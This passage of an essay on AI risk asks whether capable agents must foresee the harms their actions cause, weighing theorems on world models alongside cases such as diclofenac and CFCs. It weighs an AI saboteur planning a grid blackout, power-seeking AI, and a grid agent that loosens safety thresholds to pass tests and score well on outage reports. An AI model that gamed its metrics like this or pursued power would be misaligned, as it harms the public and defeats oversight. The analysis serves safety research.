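The 2024 proofs also assume that the agent's decision does not affect its utility through the environment. The slug forecaster meets this condition because its forecast changes nothing in the garden. The gardener does not meet it, because her pellets raise her score by killing slugs. An agent that can't change anything can't cause a catastrophe, so the theorem leaves out the agents that the foresight argument is about.

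Richens and Everitt thought that assuming an agent's actions don't affect its surroundings mostly served to simplify the proofs, and they were right. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even when their actions do affect their surroundings. In one of their examples, an AI controls a garden sprinkler and knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Its score rises if the grass is wet and falls each time it turns the sprinkler on. Because the sprinkler wets the grass, the AI's decision affects its score partly by changing the environment.

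The version of their method that Ceriscioli and Mohan presented at a workshop that year requires the agent to be optimal after every intervention, and they were still working on agents that are only nearly optimal. The experimenter must know the utility function, the full list of variables, and which variables the decision affects directly and how. So the algorithm recovers much of the causal structure behind the agent's task, but it takes as given the immediate effects of the agent's own action, which matter to the question of whether agents foresee what their actions do.

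### Agents that can pursue many goals

An agent may also have to handle many different goals in a world that stays the same. Richens, Everitt and others studied this case in 2025. In their setting, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the agent can see which. When the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the present state and the action. Each possible move is called a transition. For example, if a pump has stopped and the agent presses "start", the pump begins running with some probability. A world model, in this setting, is a set of estimates of these probabilities, one for every transition.

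A simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine simple ones in a sequence. A goal can also allow alternative sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

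The agent has a failure rate d if its chance of achieving every goal up to depth n is at least (1 − d) times the best possible chance for that goal. If a perfect robot would succeed 80 percent of the time, a robot with d = 0.1 must succeed at least 72 percent of the time. This is another regret bound, but it covers changes to the goal rather than changes to the world.

Richens and colleagues prove that for any n greater than 1, an observer can estimate every P from the way the agent responds to different goals. The error in each estimate is at most

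√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) ).

The proof again uses the point where the agent switches. To find P for the pump, the observer gives the agent a goal that requires it to press "start" on the stopped pump ten times, returning the pump to the stopped state between presses. The agent must commit at the outset to one of two results: at most r successful starts, or more than r. Suppose P is 0.7. The median number of successes is then seven, so a perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is six or less, and "at most r" when r is seven or more. By varying r and watching where the agent switches, the observer learns P to within about a tenth. More presses give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, and the bound allows for this.

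The agent needs a better model as its goals get longer, even if it fails most of the time, because for any d below 1 the error shrinks towards zero as n grows. The theorem only requires the agent to be good at the particular either-or goals that the proof uses, not at every goal up to depth n.

To test the method, Richens and colleagues generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in it, giving some longer records than others. The agents with more experience could handle deeper goals, and the observer recovered better models from them, with an average error that fell roughly as 1/√n. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's condition, but the method still worked. This makes the result more believable for real AI systems, which are also good at some things and hopeless at others. The world was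 tiny, though, and the average error over all transitions can be low even when the errors on the few that matter most are large.

In the 2025 paper, Richens and colleagues also prove a theorem about short-sighted agents, which are perfect at every goal that has to come true immediately after their first action but have no particular ability beyond that. An observer can't narrow down the transition probabilities at all from such an agent's choices. The agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work or what happens afterwards.

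This counts against premise 1 if a short-sighted agent can do great damage. The grid agent's job was close to short-sighted, since it had to loosen a threshold, pass the tests and watch the count fall. If the operators give such an agent control of something important, its competence is no evidence that it knows what will happen next year.

### Rare disasters

Many catastrophes are unlikely on any one occasion, so it matters how well an agent must know small probabilities. Suppose an agent handles goals of depth n = 101 with a failure rate of d = 0.1, so that (n − 1)(1 − d) is 90. For a transition with P = 0.5, the error is at most √(0.5/90), or about 0.075, so the agent must know that the chance is somewhere near even. For a transition with P = 0.001, the error is at most about 0.0047, which is smaller in absolute terms but nearly five times P itself.

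| True probability P | Largest error allowed (n = 101, d = 0.1) | Largest error as a multiple of P | Depth needed to keep the error below P (d = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.5 | about 220 |
| 0.001 | 0.0047 | 4.7 | about 2,200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.00015 | about 150 | about 2.2 million |

The bound permits an estimate of zero for any transition with a true probability up to 1 in 46. So an agent could be very capable by this measure and still have a model that leaves out a disaster that happens once in 46 tries. Richens and colleagues note that unless an agent is perfect at goals of unlimited depth, there can be improbable transitions it doesn't have to learn. They think this fits the intuition that limited agents need to learn only the more common ones.

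An agent may know more than the theorem requires, for example because it has read about the disaster or worked it out from something else. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent knows about a one in a thousand chance of disaster, and an agent that keeps repeating an action with that risk will probably cause a disaster eventually.

The measure of competence adds to the problem because it counts all failures equally. Failing to find an engineer and blowing up the factory each count as one failure for the maintenance robot, so it has no more reason to learn about explosions than about when engineers are away. If the score penalised explosions a million times more heavily, the agent would have to know their probability much better to do well, but the designers would have to think of explosions before they could set that penalty.

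### Disasters that cannot be undone

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from any state of the world to any other by some sequence of actions. This assumption is standard in the mathematics of decision-making, and the proof depends on it because the agent has to keep returning to the stopped pump to press "start".

The assumption excludes extinction, because nobody can return from it. It also excludes a patient's death, the loss of a species and the escape of a virus that people will never eliminate. So the theorem does not apply to any world where the catastrophes that the foresight argument is mainly about can happen. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, makes the same assumption for some of his theorems. He argues that it excludes only worlds with permanently isolated regions, not realistic control problems. But a world without people is a permanently isolated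 region, and avoiding it seems a realistic problem.

Capable agents may still know about irreversible harm. People know that a fall from a cliff would kill them without having tried it, because they have seen smaller falls and understand what falling does to a body. An AI could presumably reason in the same way. According to premise 2, a rich causal model will let an agent reason like this, from effects it knows to effects it hasn't met. The theorem can't support that claim, because it treats each transition as a fact that an observer recovers separately, so it doesn't show whether an agent that knows what small falls do will also know what large ones do.

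### The extensions of 2026

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that never act at random and always see the whole state of the world, and few real agents are like that. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state. It also shows that agents that choose at random between actions still need a model, as long as d is below one half.

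However, the guarantee becomes weaker. At depth 101 and with d = 0.1, the largest error for P = 0.001 rises from 0.0047 to about 0.037, or about 37 times P. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, with only two alternatives each, are enough to recover the model from agents that don't randomise, which makes the theorem's condition easier for an agent to meet.

Cifuentes points out that the result for partly hidden worlds holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the true states of the world, so the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals refer to the agent's observations instead, it may be able to achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the world behind those observations. People often set an AI's goals in terms of things they can measure. The grid agent's score, for example, comes from outage reports and test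 results, so it can score well without knowing about harms that never appear in them.

Nayebi relaxes the conditions in a different way, by requiring the agent to do well on average rather than on every goal in some large set. In the proofs, the agent bets on whether a certain result will follow, given what has happened so far and some sequence of actions. If one of the two answers is at least 75 percent likely in every test, an agent whose average regret is 5 percent can place at most 7.5 percent of its bets, on average, on the less likely answer. To bet this well, the agent needs a memory that distinguishes between situations that call for different bets.

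Bets on rare events are less informative, because an agent should bet against a disaster whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in five. A perfect record of bets therefore doesn't show that the agent knows which probability is correct. Nayebi proves this more generally, and avoids the problem by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. But with ten evenly spaced lotteries, even perfect choices determine the probability only to within 0.05. An agent could pass that test without distinguishing a one in a thousand chance of disaster from one in thirty.

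The betting theorems for partly hidden worlds don't require the agent to be able to retry, so the tests could include irreversible disasters. An agent that bets well on whether its own actions will cause such disasters must have some way of predicting them. This is hardly surprising, and it doesn't support the foresight argument, which depends on *power* bringing this ability. Nayebi states that the tests determine what the agent must know. No theorem of this type can establish that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

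A capable agent can even have practical reasons to leave things out of its world model. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026), which Richens co-wrote, describes agents that first pick out the actions that make sense in a situation and then predict only what those actions would do. This leaves fewer possibilities to search and gives better estimates of what each action is worth, whereas trying to predict everything often made planning less accurate. When the agent picked out the wrong actions, though, the search could fail catastrophically however good its world model was. An agent designed this way ignores what looks irrelevant to its task, which will often include side effects.

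### The saboteur and the grid agent

These theorems connect what an agent knows with how many goals it can achieve or how many changes it can cope with. None of them is about damage, so Premise 1 also needs a connection between those abilities and the power to destroy.

For the saboteur in the last section, this connection is fairly strong. Its plan has many steps, and it can't rehearse most of them. If it would succeed under a wide range of conditions, it must have learned a good deal about how grids and their operators behave. The same goes for Carlsmith's power-seeking AI. The theorems therefore support premise 1 for agents that have to overcome resistance to gain power.

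The results give premise 2 some support for the same agents. A saboteur that has learned how operators respond to one kind of failure so that it can defeat them can use that knowledge to predict what other failures would do. But it only needs to know about things that affect its success. If it releases a gas to disable a substation, it must know whether the gas will stop the engineers from getting in, but not whether the gas will also destroy the ozone layer over the next fifty years, because that makes no difference to its plan.

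The theorems barely apply to the grid agent. It has one goal that takes few steps, in conditions that hardly change, and its power comes from the company that installed it. Its success at reducing outages doesn't show that it understands blackouts. It might understand them anyway, for example if its makers built it from a language model trained on thousands of engineering reports, but then the understanding would come from its training and wouldn't be required for its power.

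Richens and colleagues infer a limit on what AI can do. If a part of the world is too complex or unpredictable to model, there is no guarantee that any agent will achieve long-term goals there. But an agent can still act there without being competent. The theorems show that nobody can reliably steer an economy or an ecosystem without a good model of it, but they leave open whether someone could wreck one without such a model.

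### A model that the agent may not use

None of this supports premise 3. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose, such as planning. They also decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

The Alignment Forum post raises the same objection to the 2024 theorem, and argues that "world model" is a misleading name for what the observer recovers. A mind usually counts as having a world model if some part of it represents the world and the rest of the mind uses that part. The theorem shows only that an observer can build a model by asking the agent the right questions. The post compares this to a result in economics. If a person's bets satisfy certain consistency rules, an economist can work out numbers for how much the person values each outcome, but this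 doesn't mean the person has those numbers in their head and calculates with them.

In the pump example, the observer learns what an agent "knows" about the pump by giving it a series of peculiar goals and watching what it does. To learn what the grid agent knows about blackouts, an observer would have to give it goals that involve blackouts. Its behavior might show that it understands very well how blackouts spread. But the company gave it the goal of reducing outages, and the theorem doesn't imply that the agent uses this understanding when it pursues that goal. Experiments are needed to find out whether present AI systems use what they know.

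Richens and colleagues suggest that engineers could consult an agent's model of the world themselves, to check the agent's plans for harm before letting it act. An observer can extract such a model from any sufficiently capable agent, and the model improves as the agent does. So far the team has demonstrated extraction only in a world of 20 states, and it leaves larger-scale methods to future research. An extracted model also isn't guaranteed to be accurate about rare or irreversible disasters, so engineers who rely on it might miss the same dangers as the agent.

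## Can an agent act effectively while knowing only part of the causal picture?

A gardener can use pellets to protect her lettuces perfectly without knowing what the pellets do to dogs. If much of the world is like this, an agent can learn to produce one effect reliably without learning what else its actions cause. This is *narrow causal competence*. The foresight argument works only if such competence is rare, at least among agents powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

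### Changing one thing at a time

A causal system has *modularity* if someone can change one mechanism, or know about it, while the others stay as they are. Modularity is central to the work of computer scientist Judea Pearl and philosopher James Woodward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses three equations to describe a gas grill in one example.

- Gas level = gas connected × gas knob
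- Flame = gas level × igniter
- Meat cooked = flame × meat on

The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. With everything connected and the knob at 3, the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. Suppose someone ignores the knob and the igniter and makes a low flame with kerosene and a match. The equation "flame = 1" then replaces the second equation. The third equation still holds, so the meat comes out rare.

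Pearl calls a change like this an intervention. It replaces one equation and leaves the rest alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that he assumes each equation describes an "autonomous" mechanism, which people can disrupt without disrupting the others.

A cook who knows only the third equation can therefore cook well without knowing about the gas supply or anything the equations leave out. If she uses the grill indoors, all three equations may still hold, and the meat may cook perfectly while her guests breathe carbon monoxide.

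Woodward defines an intervention more strictly. If we change X to find out whether it causes Y, the change counts as an intervention only if it meets four conditions.

- It alone determines the value of X.
- It doesn't affect Y except through X.
- Nothing that brings the change about also affects Y by another route.
- It leaves Y's other causes as they were.

A randomised trial can meet these conditions even when researchers don't know Y's other causes. Suppose they want to know whether a drug lowers blood pressure. Outside a trial, educated and well-insured patients may be more likely to take the drug, and they may be healthier for other reasons, so simply comparing people who take it with people who don't would be misleading. In the trial, the researchers toss a coin to decide whether each patient gets the drug. Education and insurance still affect blood pressure, but they no longer affect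 who gets the drug, so in a large trial both groups have about the same share of educated and well-insured patients. If the other group takes a dummy pill, any difference in blood pressure too large to be luck must come from the drug.

In a trial, researchers can find out whether a drug lowers blood pressure without knowing how it works, what else affects blood pressure, or what else the drug does. This makes trials very useful, but it also means researchers can learn how to produce one effect without learning about the others. If the drug makes some patients dizzy and they fall and break their hips, the trial provides no evidence of this unless someone counts the falls.

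### An agent scored on one result

Suppose an action D causes a wanted result Y and an unwanted result Z, which nobody measures. D raises the chance of Y from 0.2 to 0.8 and the chance of Z from 0 to 0.3. The causal graph has only two arrows, one from D to Y and one from D to Z.

An agent whose score counts only Y tosses a coin to decide whether to do D, until it has done D a thousand times and held back a thousand times. It sees Y about 800 times with D and 200 times without, and correctly concludes that D raises the chance of Y by 0.6. From then on it does D every time, and nobody, however well informed, could get a higher score. Z has meanwhile happened about 300 times, but the score does not count it.

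| | Agent does D | Agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Y | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of Z | 0.3 | 0 |
| Expected score, counting only Y | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Expected value if Z is as bad as Y is good | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected value if Z is ten times as bad | −2.2 | 0.2 |

If each Y is worth 1 and each Z is worth −c, D is worth 0.8 − 0.3c and doing nothing is worth 0.2. So D is the right choice only if c is less than 2. The agent is right by luck if Z is a mild headache and badly wrong if Z is a death, but its records look the same in both cases.

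If the agent starts with no idea how often D causes Z, it will have no better idea after a million attempts, because it would have seen the same number of Ys however often D caused Z. Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only things that affect the agent's utility.

We can add a third arrow, from Z to Y, to represent harms that also affect the agent's own goal. Suppose D produces Y 95 percent of the time when Z doesn't happen, but only 45 percent of the time when it does. The overall chance of Y is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45, which is 0.8 again, so the agent sees exactly what it saw before. It has learned the net effect of D, with the damage from Z already subtracted, but it can't tell from its records that Z did any damage.

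So the agent can miss even a harm that lowers its score, if the reduction is constant. Knowing about Z would help the agent only if it could prevent Z, or if conditions changed so that Z became more or less common. An agent that has to cope with any such change needs to know about Z, which is why Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to robust agents and not to this one.

Z isn't hard to learn about. If someone added a column for it to the agent's records, a thousand attempts would be enough to estimate Z's probability to within about three percentage points. An agent that records a great deal, or is curious about things that don't affect its score, might well discover Z, but it can become perfect at producing Y without doing so.

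### Models that keep only what affects the score

The agent in the example needs to know only two numbers. An agent that plans many steps ahead needs a model. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains why that model doesn't have to include Z.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards. Engineers commonly train the agent's model to predict as accurately as possible what will happen next, and only afterwards use it for planning. Grimm and colleagues argue that a model with limited capacity should concentrate on what the planning will use. To judge a *policy*, which is a way of choosing actions, a planning agent repeats a calculation called a Bellman update:

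value of a situation = average of (reward now + γ × value of the next situation)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The average covers everything that might happen next, so the agent needs a model to calculate it. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and ways of assigning values to situations if this calculation always gives the same answer with either model. An agent that uses only those policies and values will plan equally well with both.

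In the example, there are four possible outcomes: Y and Z, only Y, only Z, or neither. A full model gives the probability of each outcome with D and without it. The four probabilities must add up to 1, so the model needs three numbers for each option, or six in all. If value depends only on Y, a value-equivalent model needs only two correct numbers, the chance of Y with D and the chance of Y without it. It can be wrong about everything else, so an agent would make the same plans with a model in which D never causes Z as with one in which D always does.

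Grimm and colleagues also prove a result that favours premise 2. As we add policies and ways of assigning value, fewer and fewer models remain value equivalent to the real world, until only a perfect model is left. In the example, caring about Z would fix two more of the six numbers, and caring about whether Y and Z happen together would fix the last two. An agent with many different goals therefore needs a more complete model, but only if those goals depend on different things. A thousand more goals that concern only Y would add nothing to what the agent must know about Z.

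An agent can even perform better when its model of the world leaves things out. Grimm and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds where an agent had to navigate four rooms, catch a falling object, or balance a pole on a cart. They trained some models to predict every change in the world and others only to be value equivalent. Agents generally did better with the second kind, especially when the models had little capacity. Grimm and colleagues think the same principle helps explain the success of MuZero, a program that learned chess, Go and video games without being given the rules.

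This gives engineers a reason to build agents that ignore side effects, even if nobody thinks of it that way. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), a follow-up paper, counts it as an advantage that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Those aspects might be the colour of a chessboard, but they can also include the people in a town if the agent's reward doesn't depend on them.

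An agent that could act effectively without some piece of knowledge may still have it. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls an agent's internal summary of its past "control sufficient" if the agent can do as well with it as with a complete record. Like value equivalence, control sufficiency is relative to the rewards. But Zhu also describes how language models learn by predicting text, which contains many descriptions of actions and their consequences. A system trained this way may know about Z because its training text described Z, even if no task ever rewarded that knowledge.

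### Software and molecules

The two standard examples of narrow but dangerous skill are writing exploits and designing molecules. An exploit makes a program do something its makers didn't intend. To write one, a hacker has to learn how a particular program behaves when it receives unexpected input. She can do this with a copy on her own computer, because it has the same flaw as every other copy. But no hospital or airport relies on her copy, so she can test the exploit repeatedly without learning who would be hurt if she used it elsewhere.

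In the example, D is using the exploit, Y is control of the program, and Z is whatever stops working in places that depend on it. The program's code doesn't identify those places. That information is scattered among purchasing departments and maintenance contracts, and probably nobody has all of it.

Any competent hacker knows that hospitals use computers. This may be enough for her to think that somebody could get hurt, and the foresight argument doesn't require her to predict which hospital. But she knows it from living among other people, not from studying the program. AI systems, some of which are already very good at finding and exploiting flaws, may have picked up the same general knowledge from text. A system trained only on code and rewarded only for gaining control of programs would not need that knowledge.

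An exploit also does nothing until someone uses it. To damage a whole society, it would have to reach many important machines, which usually takes further knowledge. Some computer worms, however, have spread much further than their creators expected. The example is therefore better evidence against premise 2 than against premise 1. It shows that an agent can have a dangerous skill without knowing its effects, but not that the skill is enough to cause a catastrophe.

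*Binding affinity* measures how tightly a molecule holds its target, typically a protein in the body. Drug designers look for high affinity because a molecule that holds its target tightly can often work at a low dose. To score a candidate, a program needs information about only the candidate and that one protein. The score doesn't account for the thousands of other proteins in the body, or for what the molecule does to other species after it leaves the body. A harmless molecule can therefore have the same score as one that destroys the kidneys.

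Drug companies know this, so they test promising molecules separately for toxicity. Each test is like the extra column for Z in the agent's records. But people only test for harms they have already thought of. As with the exploit, somebody has to make and distribute the molecule before it can hurt anyone. The designer would need to know much more than the score if it had to arrange that alone, but not if a company is ready to manufacture whatever scores well.

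### The painkiller that killed the vultures

Diclofenac relieves pain by blocking enzymes that the body uses to produce inflammation. Ciba-Geigy, now Novartis, introduced it in 1973, and doctors all over the world prescribe it. After the patent expired in the early 1990s, Indian companies began to sell cheap versions, and from 1994 farmers gave it to their cattle, which it does not harm.

India may have had more than 50 million vultures before their numbers fell by over 95 percent within a few years. Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, call this the fastest decline of any bird species in recorded history. People suspected an unknown disease, a build-up of pesticides, or even deliberate poisoning by Western countries.

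Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues published the answer in 2004, in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan*. They examined 259 dead vultures and found signs of kidney failure in 219. Tests for metals, pesticides and viruses didn't explain the kidney failure. Since vultures in Pakistan live mainly on dead livestock, the team wondered whether a veterinary drug was responsible, and asked 74 vets and drug sellers which drugs could both damage the kidneys and enter the body through food. Diclofenac was the only one. They found the drug in the kidneys of all 25 vultures they tested that had died of kidney failure, and in none of the 13 without kidney failure. Then they fed 20 captive vultures meat that contained diclofenac, and 13 died. All six that ate untreated meat stayed healthy.

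The harm extended beyond the birds. Indian farmers had relied on vultures, which can eat a whole cow in 40 minutes, to clear away dead animals. Without them, carcasses rotted in the open or ended up in rivers. The carcasses also fed dogs and rats, which spread diseases such as rabies.

To estimate the effect on people, Frank and Sudarshan compared districts that had been good vulture habitat with districts that had not, before and after 1994. Death rates in the vulture districts rose by 4.7 percent relative to the others, or about 104,386 extra deaths a year among 430 million people. Frank and Sudarshan value this loss at $69.4 billion a year. The estimate assumes that death rates in the two groups of districts would otherwise have moved together, as they had in the years before 1994.

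The chemists who developed diclofenac knew what it did in people and other mammals, but this knowledge would have misled them about vultures. Unlike mammals, vultures are extremely sensitive to the drug, according to the US Geological Survey's *Vulture Die-offs in Pakistan*. The chemists were also designing a medicine for people, so they had little reason to think about which animals eat dead cattle.

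The companies that sold diclofenac for cattle were in a better position to foresee the harm. Vultures were well known to eat dead cattle. As Oaks and colleagues note, pesticides and barbiturates in livestock had occasionally poisoned scavenging birds, and other painkillers of the same type could damage the kidneys of chickens, cranes and quail. Anyone who put these facts together could have tested the drug on a few birds. When the team gave single doses of diclofenac to four captive vultures, three died within 58 hours.

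Nobody had reported giving diclofenac to birds, and nobody had blamed traces of a medicine for a major ecological disaster, so the drug's makers had no obvious reason to look for this danger. Even if they had predicted the vultures' deaths, they would still have had to work out how those deaths would affect people.

An AI that had read the veterinary literature could have known all the relevant facts, and it might well have suspected a danger to vultures. This supports premise 2 well for a very widely read system. However, the AI's foresight would have come from its reading, while the power to do the damage required only a drug that relieved pain in cattle and a way to sell it. The AI would also have had to ask what happens to a treated cow after it dies, as premise 3 assumes it would.

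### The gas that was too safe

In the 1920s, refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and leaks sometimes killed people. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, looked for safer gases and chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon don't burn, are hardly poisonous and react with almost nothing. Midgley demonstrated this in 1930 by filling his lungs with the gas and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans and foam.

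In 1974, 46 years after Midgley's work, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a description of what happens to the gas after its release. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks it down, so they estimated it could last 40 to 150 years. This gives it time to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to another oxygen atom, and can then destroy more ozone. By later estimates, one chlorine atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules.

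The ozone layer protects life on Earth from most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Molina and Rowland expected the concentration of CFCs to rise to between 10 and 30 times its level at the time. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. A simulation by Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA, published in 2009, suggests that if production had kept growing, about two thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. That loss would have caused damage at or near the scale of civilisation.

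However carefully he thought about it, Midgley could not have foreseen in 1928 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. He and his colleagues had chosen CFCs for their stability, so they could have worked out that any gas that leaked would stay in the air for a long time. But to predict the damage, they also needed to understand the chemistry of the stratosphere, which was irrelevant to refrigeration and still mostly unknown. The first good account of how sunlight makes and destroys ozone appeared in 1930, and scientists began to understand only around 1970 how a trace of another gas could destroy so much of it.

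By the early 1970s the harm was foreseeable, but experts could still miss it. The scientist James Lovelock had detected CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, yet wrote in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard.

CFCs are a harder case for the foresight argument than diclofenac. The damage was worldwide, the knowledge needed to cause it was narrow, and no amount of thought about the facts available in 1928 would have prevented it. Defenders of the argument can reply that no single agent caused the damage, and that a whole industry needed decades to do it, which gave scientists time to discover the problem. They might add that an AI much better at chemistry than Midgley could have worked out the reactions itself. Perhaps it could, but it would have needed to know what the stratosphere contains, and it would have had no reason to find that out while looking for a good refrigerant.

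### When causes are bolted together

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright disputes that all causal systems are modular. Modularity, in the sense she discusses, requires each effect to have a cause that affects nothing else in the system. Cartwright (2001), in *Modularity*, gives the example of a toaster in which a lever both pushes the rack open and breaks the electrical circuit. The rack's movement has no separate cause of this kind, because the rack is bolted to the lever, and as long as the toaster works as it should, nothing can move the rack without also breaking the circuit.

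The philosopher Daniel Hausman replies that the causes we usually mention are only part of the complete cause, and that two effects won't share all the other parts. The bolts help move the rack but don't break the circuit. Cartwright answers that the bolts are part of what makes the toaster the machine it is. They explain why the lever moves the rack, but they aren't among the causes at work inside the toaster.

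The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive long enough to reach the stratosphere and damage the ozone there. Chemists could avoid this damage only by switching to other compounds. Many manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Cartwright's objection seems at first to help the foresight argument. If causes are hard to separate, knowing one mechanism is less useful on its own, and an agent has to know more to succeed. Suppose we want to measure how strongly X affects Y, but anything we do to change X also affects Y in other ways. The change in Y is the sum of the effect through X and these other effects, so we have to know the other effects to calculate the effect through X. For example, if a treatment raises the chance of recovery from 0.2 to 0.8, perhaps 0.1 of the increase comes from the comfort of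 being looked after, and only 0.5 from the drug.

However, an agent that only wants patients to recover doesn't have to separate the two. It needs only the total effect of what it does, and Cartwright points out that randomisation helps to find this whether or not the system is modular. The separate figures matter when the agent tries something new, such as giving the drug to unconscious patients, who can't feel looked after. The objection therefore supports premise 1 for agents that have to succeed in conditions they have never tried, like the saboteur who can't rehearse a continental blackout. It gives premise 1 much less support for the agent that loosens thresholds on a power grid, because that agent can count the outages after every change.

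The objection weakens premise 2 more than it supports it. When causes are linked, an agent can't produce the effect it wants without producing others, whether or not it knows about them. Someone who makes toast breaks the circuit every time, even if he has never heard of circuits. Premise 2 also depends on the idea that understanding one mechanism helps us understand others, but Cartwright argues that causal systems differ, so what is characteristic of one need not be characteristic of another. For example, someone who knew everything about diclofenac in cattle would have wrongly expected it to be safe for vultures.

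## Can trial and error produce something destructive without understanding it?

The chemists who chose CFCs knew how to make a gas that wouldn't burn, and the companies that sold diclofenac knew how to relieve pain in cattle. They understood at least one mechanism well, but people can also get results without understanding any. In *black-box optimisation*, a person or program improves a candidate by trying variants and keeping those that score better, without a model of why they do. If this process can produce something able to do civilisation-scale damage, premise 1 is false as it stands, because the process needs no causal model.

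### A hidden string

Suppose someone has written down a secret string of 20 bits, each 0 or 1. Anyone can submit a guess and learn how many of its bits are right, but not which ones. There is a simple way to find the secret.

1. Start with any string and note its score.
2. Pick one bit at random and flip it.
3. Submit the new string.
4. Keep the new string if it scores at least as well as the old one. Otherwise go back to the old one.
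5. Repeat from step 2.

Computer scientists call this randomised local search, as in *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018).

There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible strings, so someone who submits random guesses needs about a million tries on average. Flipping bits is much faster. If k bits are still wrong, the next flip corrects one of them with probability k/20, so the average wait is 20/k tries. In the worst case all 20 bits are wrong at the start, and the average total is

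20/20 + 20/19 + … + 20/2 + 20/1 ≈ 72.

The final bit alone accounts for 20 of these tries. The whole search takes as many tries, on average, as collecting a full set of 20 coupons when each one arrives at random. *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics* (2018) uses this comparison to bound the search time for strings of any length. A random starting string usually has about half its bits right, which lowers the average to about 58. Doerr and Doerr (2013) prove the formula for this in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*. With 100 bits, guessing takes about 10³⁰ tries on average, while flipping takes at most about 519.

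Whoever runs this search doesn't have to know whether the bits are the settings of a radio or the safety thresholds of a power grid. The search ends with the right string but no explanation of why it is right, and it has to start over if the secret changes. Richens and Everitt's theorem therefore doesn't apply, because it covers only agents that do well after a change without practice.

Only the score guides the search. If the score showed only whether the whole string was right, flipping bits would be no faster than guessing. The example is also unusually easy, because correcting a bit raises the score whatever the other bits are. In many real problems, a change helps only in combination with others, so a search that changes one thing at a time can get stuck.

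### Evolution without foresight

Natural selection shows that trial and error can produce extremely elaborate things. Organisms copy themselves with small errors, and the versions that leave more descendants become more common. Lehman, Clune and colleagues point out in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) that evolution has no foresight, and that natural selection has no specific target, unlike a breeder who wants faster horses. Organisms succeed by reproducing, without anyone evaluating them.

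Trial and error can produce very destructive results without foresight. In the fourteenth century, plague killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people within about five years. Each infection was a trial, and the lineages that spread better became more common. Once a germ could pass easily from one host to the next, repeated copying was enough to cause an epidemic. The deaths were much like a side effect, since a host's death often does nothing to help a germ spread.

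Evolution doesn't even protect organisms from the damage they do to themselves. The bacterium *Pseudomonas veronii* does best in more acidic surroundings but makes its surroundings more alkaline as it grows. *Modifying and reacting to the environmental pH can drive bacterial interactions* describes populations that changed their surroundings so much that they died out. If an agent is able to look ahead, a disaster that would defeat its own purposes gives it a reason to do so.

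The largest example is the Great Oxidation Event. The early Earth's air held almost no oxygen. Then the ancestors of today's cyanobacteria evolved a kind of photosynthesis that uses water and releases oxygen as waste. For a long time, other chemicals used up this oxygen soon after it appeared. About 2.45 billion years ago, according to *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, oxygen rose from about one part per million or less to probably about 1 percent of the atmosphere. At about the same time, ice spread almost to the Equator. Scientists believe the two events are connected, because oxygen reacts with methane, a greenhouse gas, and removes it from the air.

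People often say that the oxygen killed much of the life that existed then. *The strange history of atmospheric oxygen* presents this as an established fact and as one of the worst biological disasters in the planet's history. But it also puts oxygen after the rise at roughly today's level, about twenty times the estimate above, so it may not be a reliable source.

Algeo and Shen (2023) are less sure. In *Theory and classification of mass extinction causation*, they write that evidence of a mass extinction among the microbes of the time "remains scant", partly because microbes leave a poor record. They still think it reasonable to infer that a great many died, since oxygen harms unprotected cells and is toxic to the kinds of microbe that were then dominant. But some cells may have been protected. The science magazine Eos reports that genetic reconstructions suggest some microbes had enzymes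 for dealing with harmful forms of oxygen a billion years earlier.
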